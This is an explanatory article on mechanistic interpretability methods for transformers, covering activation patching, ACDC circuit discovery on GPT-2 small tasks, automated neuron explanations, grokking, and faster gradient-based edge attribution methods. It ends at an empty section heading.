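# Circuit discovery, neuron explanations and training dynamics in mechanistic interpretability

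## What the three methods ask about a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write down an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes the algorithm that the weights end up carrying out, so researchers have to recover it from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual way of doing this as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal.

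Three studies from 2023 each made a version of this work widely known. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used one language model to describe what makes individual neurons in another fire. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) followed a mechanism as it formed during training. All three studied transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude.

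### From a prompt to a prediction

A capable language model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports four tokens for "Colosseum" alone in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights are free to download. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that is the starting state at the token's position.

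The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes in the current vector, computes an update and adds the update back. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

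final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

This sum makes transformers unusually easy to analyze in parts, because a researcher can examine or replace one term without understanding the rest.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. It turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to average a third set of vectors (the values), and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. A head can therefore bring information from "Colosseum" to the later token "of", but not the other way.

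An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its hidden units, called neurons, computes a weighted sum of the residual stream vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this number is large. The activation scales a fixed vector, and the layer adds the scaled vectors of all its neurons to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. The network in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment has this ratio, with 128 dimensions and 512 neurons. It has four heads and only one layer, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3.

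An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that any part of the network, not just a neuron, produces on a given input. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, while weights stay fixed after training.

At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. During training, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

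### Ablation and activation patching

The anatomy alone does not show which parts matter for "Rome". The most direct test is to interfere with a part and run the model again. Ablation does this by removing a component's information. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the value the component produced on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, and they consider mean ablation slightly more principled. The alternatives to zero ablation are motivated by the concern that an unnatural value may damage the output merely because later layers received nothing like it in training. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based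 Language Models*, raise this objection to zeros and to random noise. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from other inputs for the same reason, although they also ran their experiments with zeros.

Activation patching makes the choice of the other input deliberate. The researcher replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. PatchLens, a browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues built for people without a research background, offers a small example. It takes three runs:

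1. The model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris", and the software saves the activations.
2. The model processes the Colosseum prompt and predicts "Rome".
3. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the software overwrites one residual stream vector at layer 20 with the vector saved at the word "Tower".

In the third run the model predicts "Paris". Everything else in that run came from the Colosseum prompt, so this one vector carried enough information to switch the answer. The experiment does not show which head or MLP layer added that information, because a vector at layer 20 holds everything that earlier layers added at that position. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to start with coarse patches like this one and move to finer ones. The finest patches change one component's output only in the input to one later component.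 This is possible because every component's input is a sum, so researchers can change a term for one later component and leave it unchanged for the rest. Such a connection between two components is an edge in the model's computational graph.

Patching can find only the parts of a model that behave differently on the two prompts. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" can find parts that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" can find parts that handle the language. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel as a leader and one about Joe Biden will miss a component that only makes the answer a country, because it behaves alike on both.

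The direction of the patch matters too. Circuit research usually pairs a clean prompt with a corrupted one, which is similar but lacks the information that the behaviour depends on. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to keep it. If component C gives the right answer only when A and B both supply clean information, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing, so someone who corrupts them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

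Real models contain this kind of redundancy. In some cases, when researchers ablate a head, backup heads that were not doing its job before take over part of it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which the backups restored about 0.7 of the missing effect, making the original head look much less important than it was.

A component's effect when patched alone may change once another component changes. If patching a head moves the output score by 0.5, that head might not still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on one connection of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for that connection,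 though they treat the result as exploratory.

All of these experiments need a measure of how much the output changed. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus that of a rival such as "Paris", which ignores every other token. KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability in the first distribution to its probability in the second, and averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. The result is zero only when the distributions are identical. If the intact model gives "Rome" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and the altered model gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order has to be fixed in advance, and Conmy and colleagues put the full model first. KL divergence reflects every change in the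 prediction, including changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Researchers studying single neurons instead measure the correlation between a neuron's real activations over a stretch of text and its predicted activations. Correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. It ignores scale, so a prediction that is half the true value at every token still scores 1.

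### Information that is present and information that is used

An activation can contain information that plays no part in the output. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property was recoverable from the activations. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but this is no evidence that the pond represents the word. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see the network's behaviour change.

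The Eiffel Tower example contains both kinds of evidence. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. At layer 20, above the word "Tower", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. So the city was recoverable at that point, and the patch then showed that the model's answer depends on the vector. But the patch moved the entire vector, so a part other than the one readable as "Paris" may have caused the effect.

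### What each method explains

The results of one method cannot replace those of another. Researchers can find that a head belongs to a circuit without being able to describe what it computes. They can also describe a neuron accurately even though it contributes nothing to the behaviour whose circuit they are studying. Studying a finished model cannot show when its parts formed during training.

Circuit discovery identifies which components produce one behaviour on one set of prompts. Conmy and colleagues illustrate it with earlier work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model continues with a two-digit number above 17. Researchers write many prompts of this form and choose a measure, here the probability on numbers above 17 minus the probability on the rest. They also decide whether to divide the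 model into whole heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Then they patch the connections one by one and discard those that make little difference, a stage that Conmy and colleagues automated with an algorithm called ACDC. The result is a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections. The evidence for it comes from intervening on the trained model. Researchers run the circuit on the real prompts, fill every other connection with activations from corrupted inputs, and compare the output with the full model's. A circuit that passes this test shows where the computation happens, but finding out what each part does takes further work.

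Automated neuron explanation describes what a single neuron responds to across all kinds of text. A second language model receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. A description counts as good if the activations predicted from it correlate with the real ones. But a description such as "words for colours" can be taken to claim more than when the neuron fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes the reading that the neuron fires on all and only the text that refers to the concept from the reading that the neuron is a causal link between the concept and the output. Predicting activations gives evidence about only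 the first reading.

Short phrases also fit badly when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it fires on several apparently unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern of activation across many neurons. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. These come from a dictionary that usually has several times more entries than the vector has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|,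 where h is the original vector, ĥ is its reconstruction, the zᵢ are the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers can then describe a feature in words, as they would a neuron.

Training-dynamics analysis examines a sequence of checkpoints to find how a mechanism arose. Nanda and colleagues trained their small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks of this kind show grokking, which is sudden success on unseen examples long after they have fitted the training data. An explanation describes which mechanism grew when, and how its growth relates to the jump in performance. The evidence consists of measurements repeated across training. The most useful is a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly and tracks the mechanism before performance jumps.

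The loss alone does not show what changed inside the network, because it measures only how well the network performs. Nanda and colleagues therefore first identified the mechanism in the finished network, then ablated parts of it and recomputed the loss throughout training. Any mistake in the account of the finished network carries over to this analysis. A curve that moves before the jump also does not prove that the mechanism caused the jump. Proving that requires intervening in training, for instance by clamping, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe as freezing selected activations while the network is still learning.

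## Finding a circuit by removing connections

Before 2023, researchers found circuits in language models by hand. They patched one connection and used the result to decide which to patch next. Conmy and colleagues noticed that several of these studies had followed the same workflow. The researchers chose a behaviour, prompts and a metric, chose the units of the graph, and then patched until only the necessary connections were left. Their method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching, which is the time-consuming part.

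### Two circuits found by hand

The two best-known examples come from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer in each.

One is the circuit for prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", a task that Conmy and colleagues call Greater-Than. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) generated thousands of these sentences, using 120 nouns for things that have a duration. Their metric was the probability of valid end years minus the probability of invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. For the corrupted input, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, giving "The war lasted from 1501 to 15". Almost any ending is now valid, so a component that normally passes on the 17 no longer provides useful information.

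Hanna and colleagues began at the output and patched each component's direct connection to it. MLP layers 8 to 11 mattered most. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so these layers could not have obtained the 17 directly from earlier in the sentence, and some attention head must have moved it to their position. Patching the connections into the four MLP layers identified a few such heads in layers 5 to 9. To check the result, they gave the real prompt only to this circuit and the corrupted prompt to the rest of the model. The metric was 72.7%, not far below that of the intact model. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model now gave impossible years a higher probability than possible ones.

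The other example is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. It averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, so none is repeated and none is the obvious answer.

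They also worked backwards from the output, and found a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend strongly to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Previous token heads and induction heads together supply the same signal by another route. S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the last word of the prompt, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because hedging avoids a very high loss when the model is wrong. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, backup name movers took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

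### The ACDC rule

To run ACDC, a researcher supplies the prompts, a corrupted version of each, the graph and a threshold τ (tau). Conmy and colleagues usually divided each head into its query, key and value inputs, which gives GPT-2 small 32,923 edges. The software runs the model once on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. To remove an edge, it replaces the value that the sending component passes to the receiving component with the stored corrupted value.

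Write G for the full model and H for the subgraph that remains at any moment. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Set H equal to G, so that the KL divergence between their predictions is zero.
2. Sort the components from the output back to the input, and start at the output.
3. Take one edge that enters the current component, and remove it temporarily along with everything already deleted.
4. Run the model on the real prompts, and compute the average KL divergence from G's predictions to those of the reduced graph.
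5. Delete the edge for good if KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ. Otherwise put it back.
6. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component, until none are left.

Because the algorithm works backwards, it does not need to evaluate components that no longer affect the output. Once it has removed every edge out of a head, changing the head's inputs cannot change the output. Removing the edges into that head therefore does not raise the divergence, so the algorithm removes them too.

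The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but the total increase can be much larger. For example, Heimersheim and Janiak found by hand how a small four-layer model of Python code predicts the next variable name in a function's documentation, or docstring. On this task, ACDC with τ = 0.095 kept 34 of the model's 1,377 edges, and the final divergence was 1.2, more than ten times the threshold. With τ = 0.005, it kept 258 edges and the divergence was 0.33. There is no correct value of τ, so researchers usually run the algorithm at many values and choose a compromise between a small circuit and an accurate one.

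Each test requires running the model again on all the prompts. One search for the IOI circuit, with 50 prompts and undivided heads, took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Edge attribution patching, a later method, avoids most of this computation by using gradients to estimate the effects. Some researchers still prefer the slow search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the original accuracy, while equally large circuits from a gradient-based method kept 2–15%.

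### An invented example with three edges

Suppose that edges A, B and C all enter the output, and that τ = 0.05. C is irrelevant to the behaviour. A and B carry the same information, and either is nearly enough by itself. These numbers are invented:

| Edge tested | KL before | KL after removal | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | delete |
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | delete |
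| B | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | keep |

The algorithm returns a circuit that contains only B. Removing A barely changed the model's predictions because B was still there, but when the algorithm tested B, no substitute was left. If it had tested B first, it would have deleted B and kept A. Both circuits reproduce the model's predictions equally well, but each leaves out half of the mechanism.

Lowering the threshold to τ = 0.015 would help here. ACDC would still remove C, but removing A would have too large an effect, and so would removing B with A in place. But if A and B were perfect substitutes, removing just one would have no effect, so no positive threshold would keep both. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this property, in which an MLP layer computes the logical OR of two heads. ACDC kept one head and removed the other.

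This problem also occurs outside toy models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for OR relations in the IOI circuit and found that the interchangeable edges came almost exclusively from components with the same function. To address this, they combine ACDC's noising tests with denoising tests, which restore clean activations and so reveal both inputs to an OR.

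ACDC tests edges in a partly arbitrary order. It has to go from later layers to earlier ones, but within a layer it usually tests higher-numbered heads first, and a head's number has no meaning. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by testing lower-numbered heads first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also found that ACDC's circuit for IOI depends on the order.

### What ACDC recovered

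ACDC became known for its result on the Greater-Than prompts, where it selected 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered all five component types in that circuit.

This is impressive for an algorithm with no information about the earlier findings, but the recovery is partial. Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, and ACDC found about a quarter of them. The run used the difference in probability between valid and invalid years as its metric, with τ = 0.01585, rather than the standard algorithm's KL divergence.

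On IOI, they used KL divergence with τ = 0.0575 and found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. This circuit was enough to do the task.

Because a single run at a well-chosen threshold is weak evidence of a method's reliability, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods over a wide range of settings. Both older methods came from research on pruning (removing parts of a network, often to make it smaller or faster) and needed some changes.

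Subnetwork Probing comes from Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, who used it to find parts of a language model that could label parts of speech or parse sentences. It searches for the whole circuit at once. In the adapted version, every component has a mask m between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

m × (clean activation) + (1 − m) × (corrupted activation).

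Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. It lowers the sum of the KL divergence and a penalty, which is λ times the expected share of nonzero masks. A larger λ sets more masks to zero. At the end, the software rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Head importance pruning comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, who found that they could remove 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, a language model from Google, with no noticeable loss. The adapted version gives each component the score

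average over prompts of |(clean output − corrupted output) · gradient|,

where the gradient is the rate at which the metric changes with the component's output. The product estimates the effect of patching the component, on the assumption that the metric changes in a straight line. The researcher keeps the k components with the highest scores. This is very fast, but each score describes the intact model and does not take account of what else has gone.

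Conmy and colleagues scored the three methods by treating circuit discovery as a classification problem, with the manual circuit as the correct answer. The true positive rate is the share of the manual circuit's edges that a method selects, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it selects. Varying τ, λ or k gives a series of these pairs, which form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing.

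They tested three circuits found by hand and two that were known in advance. The latter came from tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes what proportion of a list so far consists of the letter x, and the other reverses a list. A selection of the areas shows how much depends on the settings:

| Circuit | Metric | Replacement values | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Head importance |
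|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | corrupted input | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | corrupted input | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | corrupted input | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | corrupted input | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | logit difference | corrupted input | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| IOI | KL divergence | zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
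| tracr, proportion | distance from right answer | corrupted input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| tracr, reverse | distance from right answer | corrupted input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| tracr, proportion | distance from right answer | zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| tracr, reverse | distance from right answer | zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence and corrupted inputs, ACDC did best on all three language tasks. Scoring by edges is a little unfair to the other two methods, because they select whole components and so include every edge between them. But ACDC also did better than they did when scored by components.

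### Where the search goes wrong

ACDC's advantage over other methods depends on the metric. On Greater-Than, its area under the ROC curve falls from 0.853 with KL divergence to 0.461 with probability difference. Yet the 68-edge circuit came from a run that used probability difference, so one threshold can give a clean circuit even when performance across all thresholds is no better than guessing.

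One reason to prefer KL divergence is that a search for the highest task score can select a subgraph that scores far higher than the full model and so does not describe it well. In these experiments, the full model's logit difference on the IOI prompts was 4.11, but some subgraphs exceeded 15.

The same issue explains why ACDC misses the negative name movers. These heads lower the logit difference, so deleting them improves the score, and an algorithm designed to keep the score high will always delete them. Conmy and colleagues did not recover them with logit difference at any threshold. KL divergence counts a change in either direction as damage, so it can in principle detect such heads, but it did so only at very low thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, the circuit grew to 443 edges and included negative heads, along with several heads that the manual study had not mentioned.

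The choice of replacement values matters as much as the metric. On the tracr models, ACDC with zero ablation recovered both circuits perfectly at every positive threshold. It did poorly with values from corrupted inputs, and much worse than chance on the list-reversing model. This is partly because some tracr components depend only on a token's position, so their values are the same for every list. To have any chance of finding these components, the researchers also had to scramble the position information in the corrupted inputs.

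Zeros are not better in general. On IOI they cut ACDC's area from 0.869 to 0.539. On the docstring task, with logit difference and the same threshold in both runs, zeros gave a circuit of 177 edges with a divergence of 3.35, while corrupted inputs gave one of 98 edges with a divergence of 0.67. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to check against, so they cannot use the areas to tell which choice is right.

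The manual circuits are also an imperfect standard. The version of the IOI circuit used for scoring has 1,041 edges, but nobody had tested them one by one. Wang and colleagues described which classes of heads feed into which, and Conmy and colleagues created the edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers, which the original study had mostly not examined.

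Wang and colleagues had themselves shown that their circuit was incomplete. By itself, it reached 87% of the model's logit difference. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model would make the two differ most. The largest gap they found was 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. So the full model had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked.

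When ACDC disagrees with a manual circuit, the mistake is sometimes in the manual circuit. On the docstring task, ACDC left out two heads that Heimersheim and Janiak had included, but these turned out not to matter on the prompts used. It also selected a head that was missing from their main circuit but which they had later added because it improved performance. An ROC curve that treats the original eight heads as the correct answer would count all three differences as errors.

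### Searching a scrambled network

A search over thousands of edges might also find a circuit that produces the right outputs even though the trained model never uses it. Cao and colleagues tested for this with networks whose weights they reset at random. Their method scored 86.9 at parsing sentences with the trained model but only 39.8 with a completely reset one, which suggests that most of the ability came from the model rather than the search.

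Conmy and colleagues adapted the test to circuits. They shuffled the weights inside each attention layer and the bias terms of the MLP layers, which destroys the algorithm but roughly preserves properties such as the average size of activations. They then used each method to search the scrambled network for a subgraph that matched the original network's predictions, which a good method should fail to find.

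The main test used a two-layer model and text with repeated sequences. For instance, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model can predict "ley" by using induction heads to copy what followed "Durs" earlier. All three methods came much closer to the original predictions when they searched the trained network. However, Subnetwork Probing and head importance pruning also made progress on the scrambled network when they used zeros, and Subnetwork Probing made some with corrupted inputs. This suggests they are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist. The result is reassuring about ACDC, but it covers only one behaviour in a model with 305 edges.

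### Working out what the parts do

ACDC's output is only a subgraph, so a person still has to form hypotheses about what each part does and test them.

The Greater-Than study shows how much work this takes. Hanna and colleagues first found from the attention weights that the heads in the circuit attend to the last two digits of the start year. They then applied the logit lens to each component's output. The heads raised the score of the start year, so they were apparently passing it on. MLP layers 9 and 10 raised the scores of later years, and layer 11 favoured roughly the next 50 years, perhaps because wars rarely last longer than that.

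Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 could be patched with almost no effect. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because a neuron's activation only scales one fixed pattern of scores, while the right pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons, added together, gave a rough version of the comparison.

Tests on new prompts then revealed a limit of the mechanism that no one could have inferred from the list of edges. When the sentence gives the year in which something ended and asks when it started, the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 small still predicts a later one, using the same circuit.

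The choice of units in the graph can also hide the separate jobs a component does. In the docstring model, one head does two jobs at two positions in the text. Heimersheim and Janiak could tell the jobs apart because they analysed each position separately. The ACDC runs on that model treated the head as a single unit across all positions, so their output cannot distinguish the two jobs.

Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC on a behaviour that nobody had mapped. After a sentence such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 small predicts "he". The search pointed to an MLP layer at the word "is", an unexpected place for information about gender. They still had to inspect the attention patterns in a normal run and do more patching to explain how the information got there.

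Language models can now do some of this interpretation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including IOI and Greater-Than. The agent proposed a role for each component, designed patching experiments, and revised its proposals over several rounds. Its descriptions often matched those of the human experts, but not consistently.

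Some of the agreement may come from memory, because Claude could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their functions without running any experiments. To test this, Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy on IOI fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so it was not relying on memory alone. The published descriptions were also not always right. In another model, experts had labelled one head a "previous-token" head, but across 150 ordinary texts it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time.

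## Faster circuit searches and how they are scored

ACDC tests one edge at a time, and each test takes a forward pass, which is a full run of the model. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour in GPT-2 small. These counts are below the model's roughly 32,000 edges because ACDC skips components it has already cut off. The search is slower on larger models because each pass takes longer and there are more edges to test. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges, since every component connects to all later ones. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.87 million edges. Using more prompts also slows the search. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) ran ACDC on GPT-2 small using an Nvidia H100 processor, which took more than five hours with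 200 IOI prompts and more than eleven with 400.

### Estimating every edge at once

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which replaces the tests with an estimate.

Suppose an edge carries the vector a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. Let M(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of what this edge carries while the model otherwise runs normally on the clean prompt. Patching the edge changes the metric by M(a′) − M(a). Computing M(a′) exactly takes a forward pass for every edge. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this by treating M as a straight line:

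M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) gives how fast the metric changes with each number in a. If a is (2, 1), a′ is (1, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the activation changes by (−1, 2) and the estimate is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9. Patching this edge should lower the metric by about 0.9.

The running time hardly depends on the number of edges because each factor in the product depends on only one end of the edge. The change a′ − a is the difference between the sender's outputs on the two prompts, so it is the same for every receiver. The receiver's input is a sum, so the gradient with respect to any one term equals the gradient with respect to the whole input and is the same for every sender. Two forward passes provide all the changes, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, provides all the gradients. After that, each edge needs only one multiplication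 of two stored vectors. EAP took 21 seconds on the 200 prompts that took ACDC five hours.

Head importance pruning uses the same formula for whole components. EAP applies it to edges and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task, and EAP better matched the circuits researchers had found by hand on two of the three.

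This result is strange because EAP only approximates the kind of effect that ACDC measures, and does so poorly. In the docstring model, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Inaccurate estimates can still produce a useful ranking if the important edges end up near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

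### Where the straight line fails

The estimate fails badly when the metric has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. Suppose the metric is M(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. If x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. With KL divergence, every edge gets a score of zero, because the divergence between the intact model and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. EAP therefore cannot use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC.

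Integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input tokens matter, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. At x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change in x, −2, gives −0.8, which is close to the true value of −1.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG. Averaging separately for each edge would bring back the cost that EAP avoids, so they blend the token embeddings of the two prompts and run the model on the mixture. The score of an edge from u to v is

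(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, e and e′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss at the receiver's input. The loss can be the negative of the task metric or the KL divergence. Five steps are enough, so EAP-IG costs about five times as much as EAP however many edges there are.

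On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, and sometimes far better. For prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb must be plural, EAP's circuits were useless with fewer than 1,000 edges because EAP scored the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which most of the circuit depends on, too low. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by actual patching effects exceeded 80%.

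Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature. With δ for the change in the activation, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If M(x) = x² and x goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The first term gives 4 and the second gives the missing 4. The software never has to build H, because differentiating δ · ∇M(a) once more gives Hδ directly. But this takes an extra backward pass for each component, so the cost again grows with the size of the model.

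A second-order correction does not help in the saturation example, where the curvature at x = 2 is also zero. It can also overshoot when the change is large. Zhang and Wang's remedy is to divide the change into several steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | First order | Second order | Second order, five steps |
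|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, one head has the seventh-largest true effect but ranks 27th by the first-order estimate, and the correction moves it up to 12th. The gains on factual recall are small. Even after five steps, the average error there is nearly half the full range of true effects. In models with 8 billion parameters or more, the single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours per task on one processor, compared with about 25 days for integrated gradients computed separately for each head.

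### Learning which edges to keep

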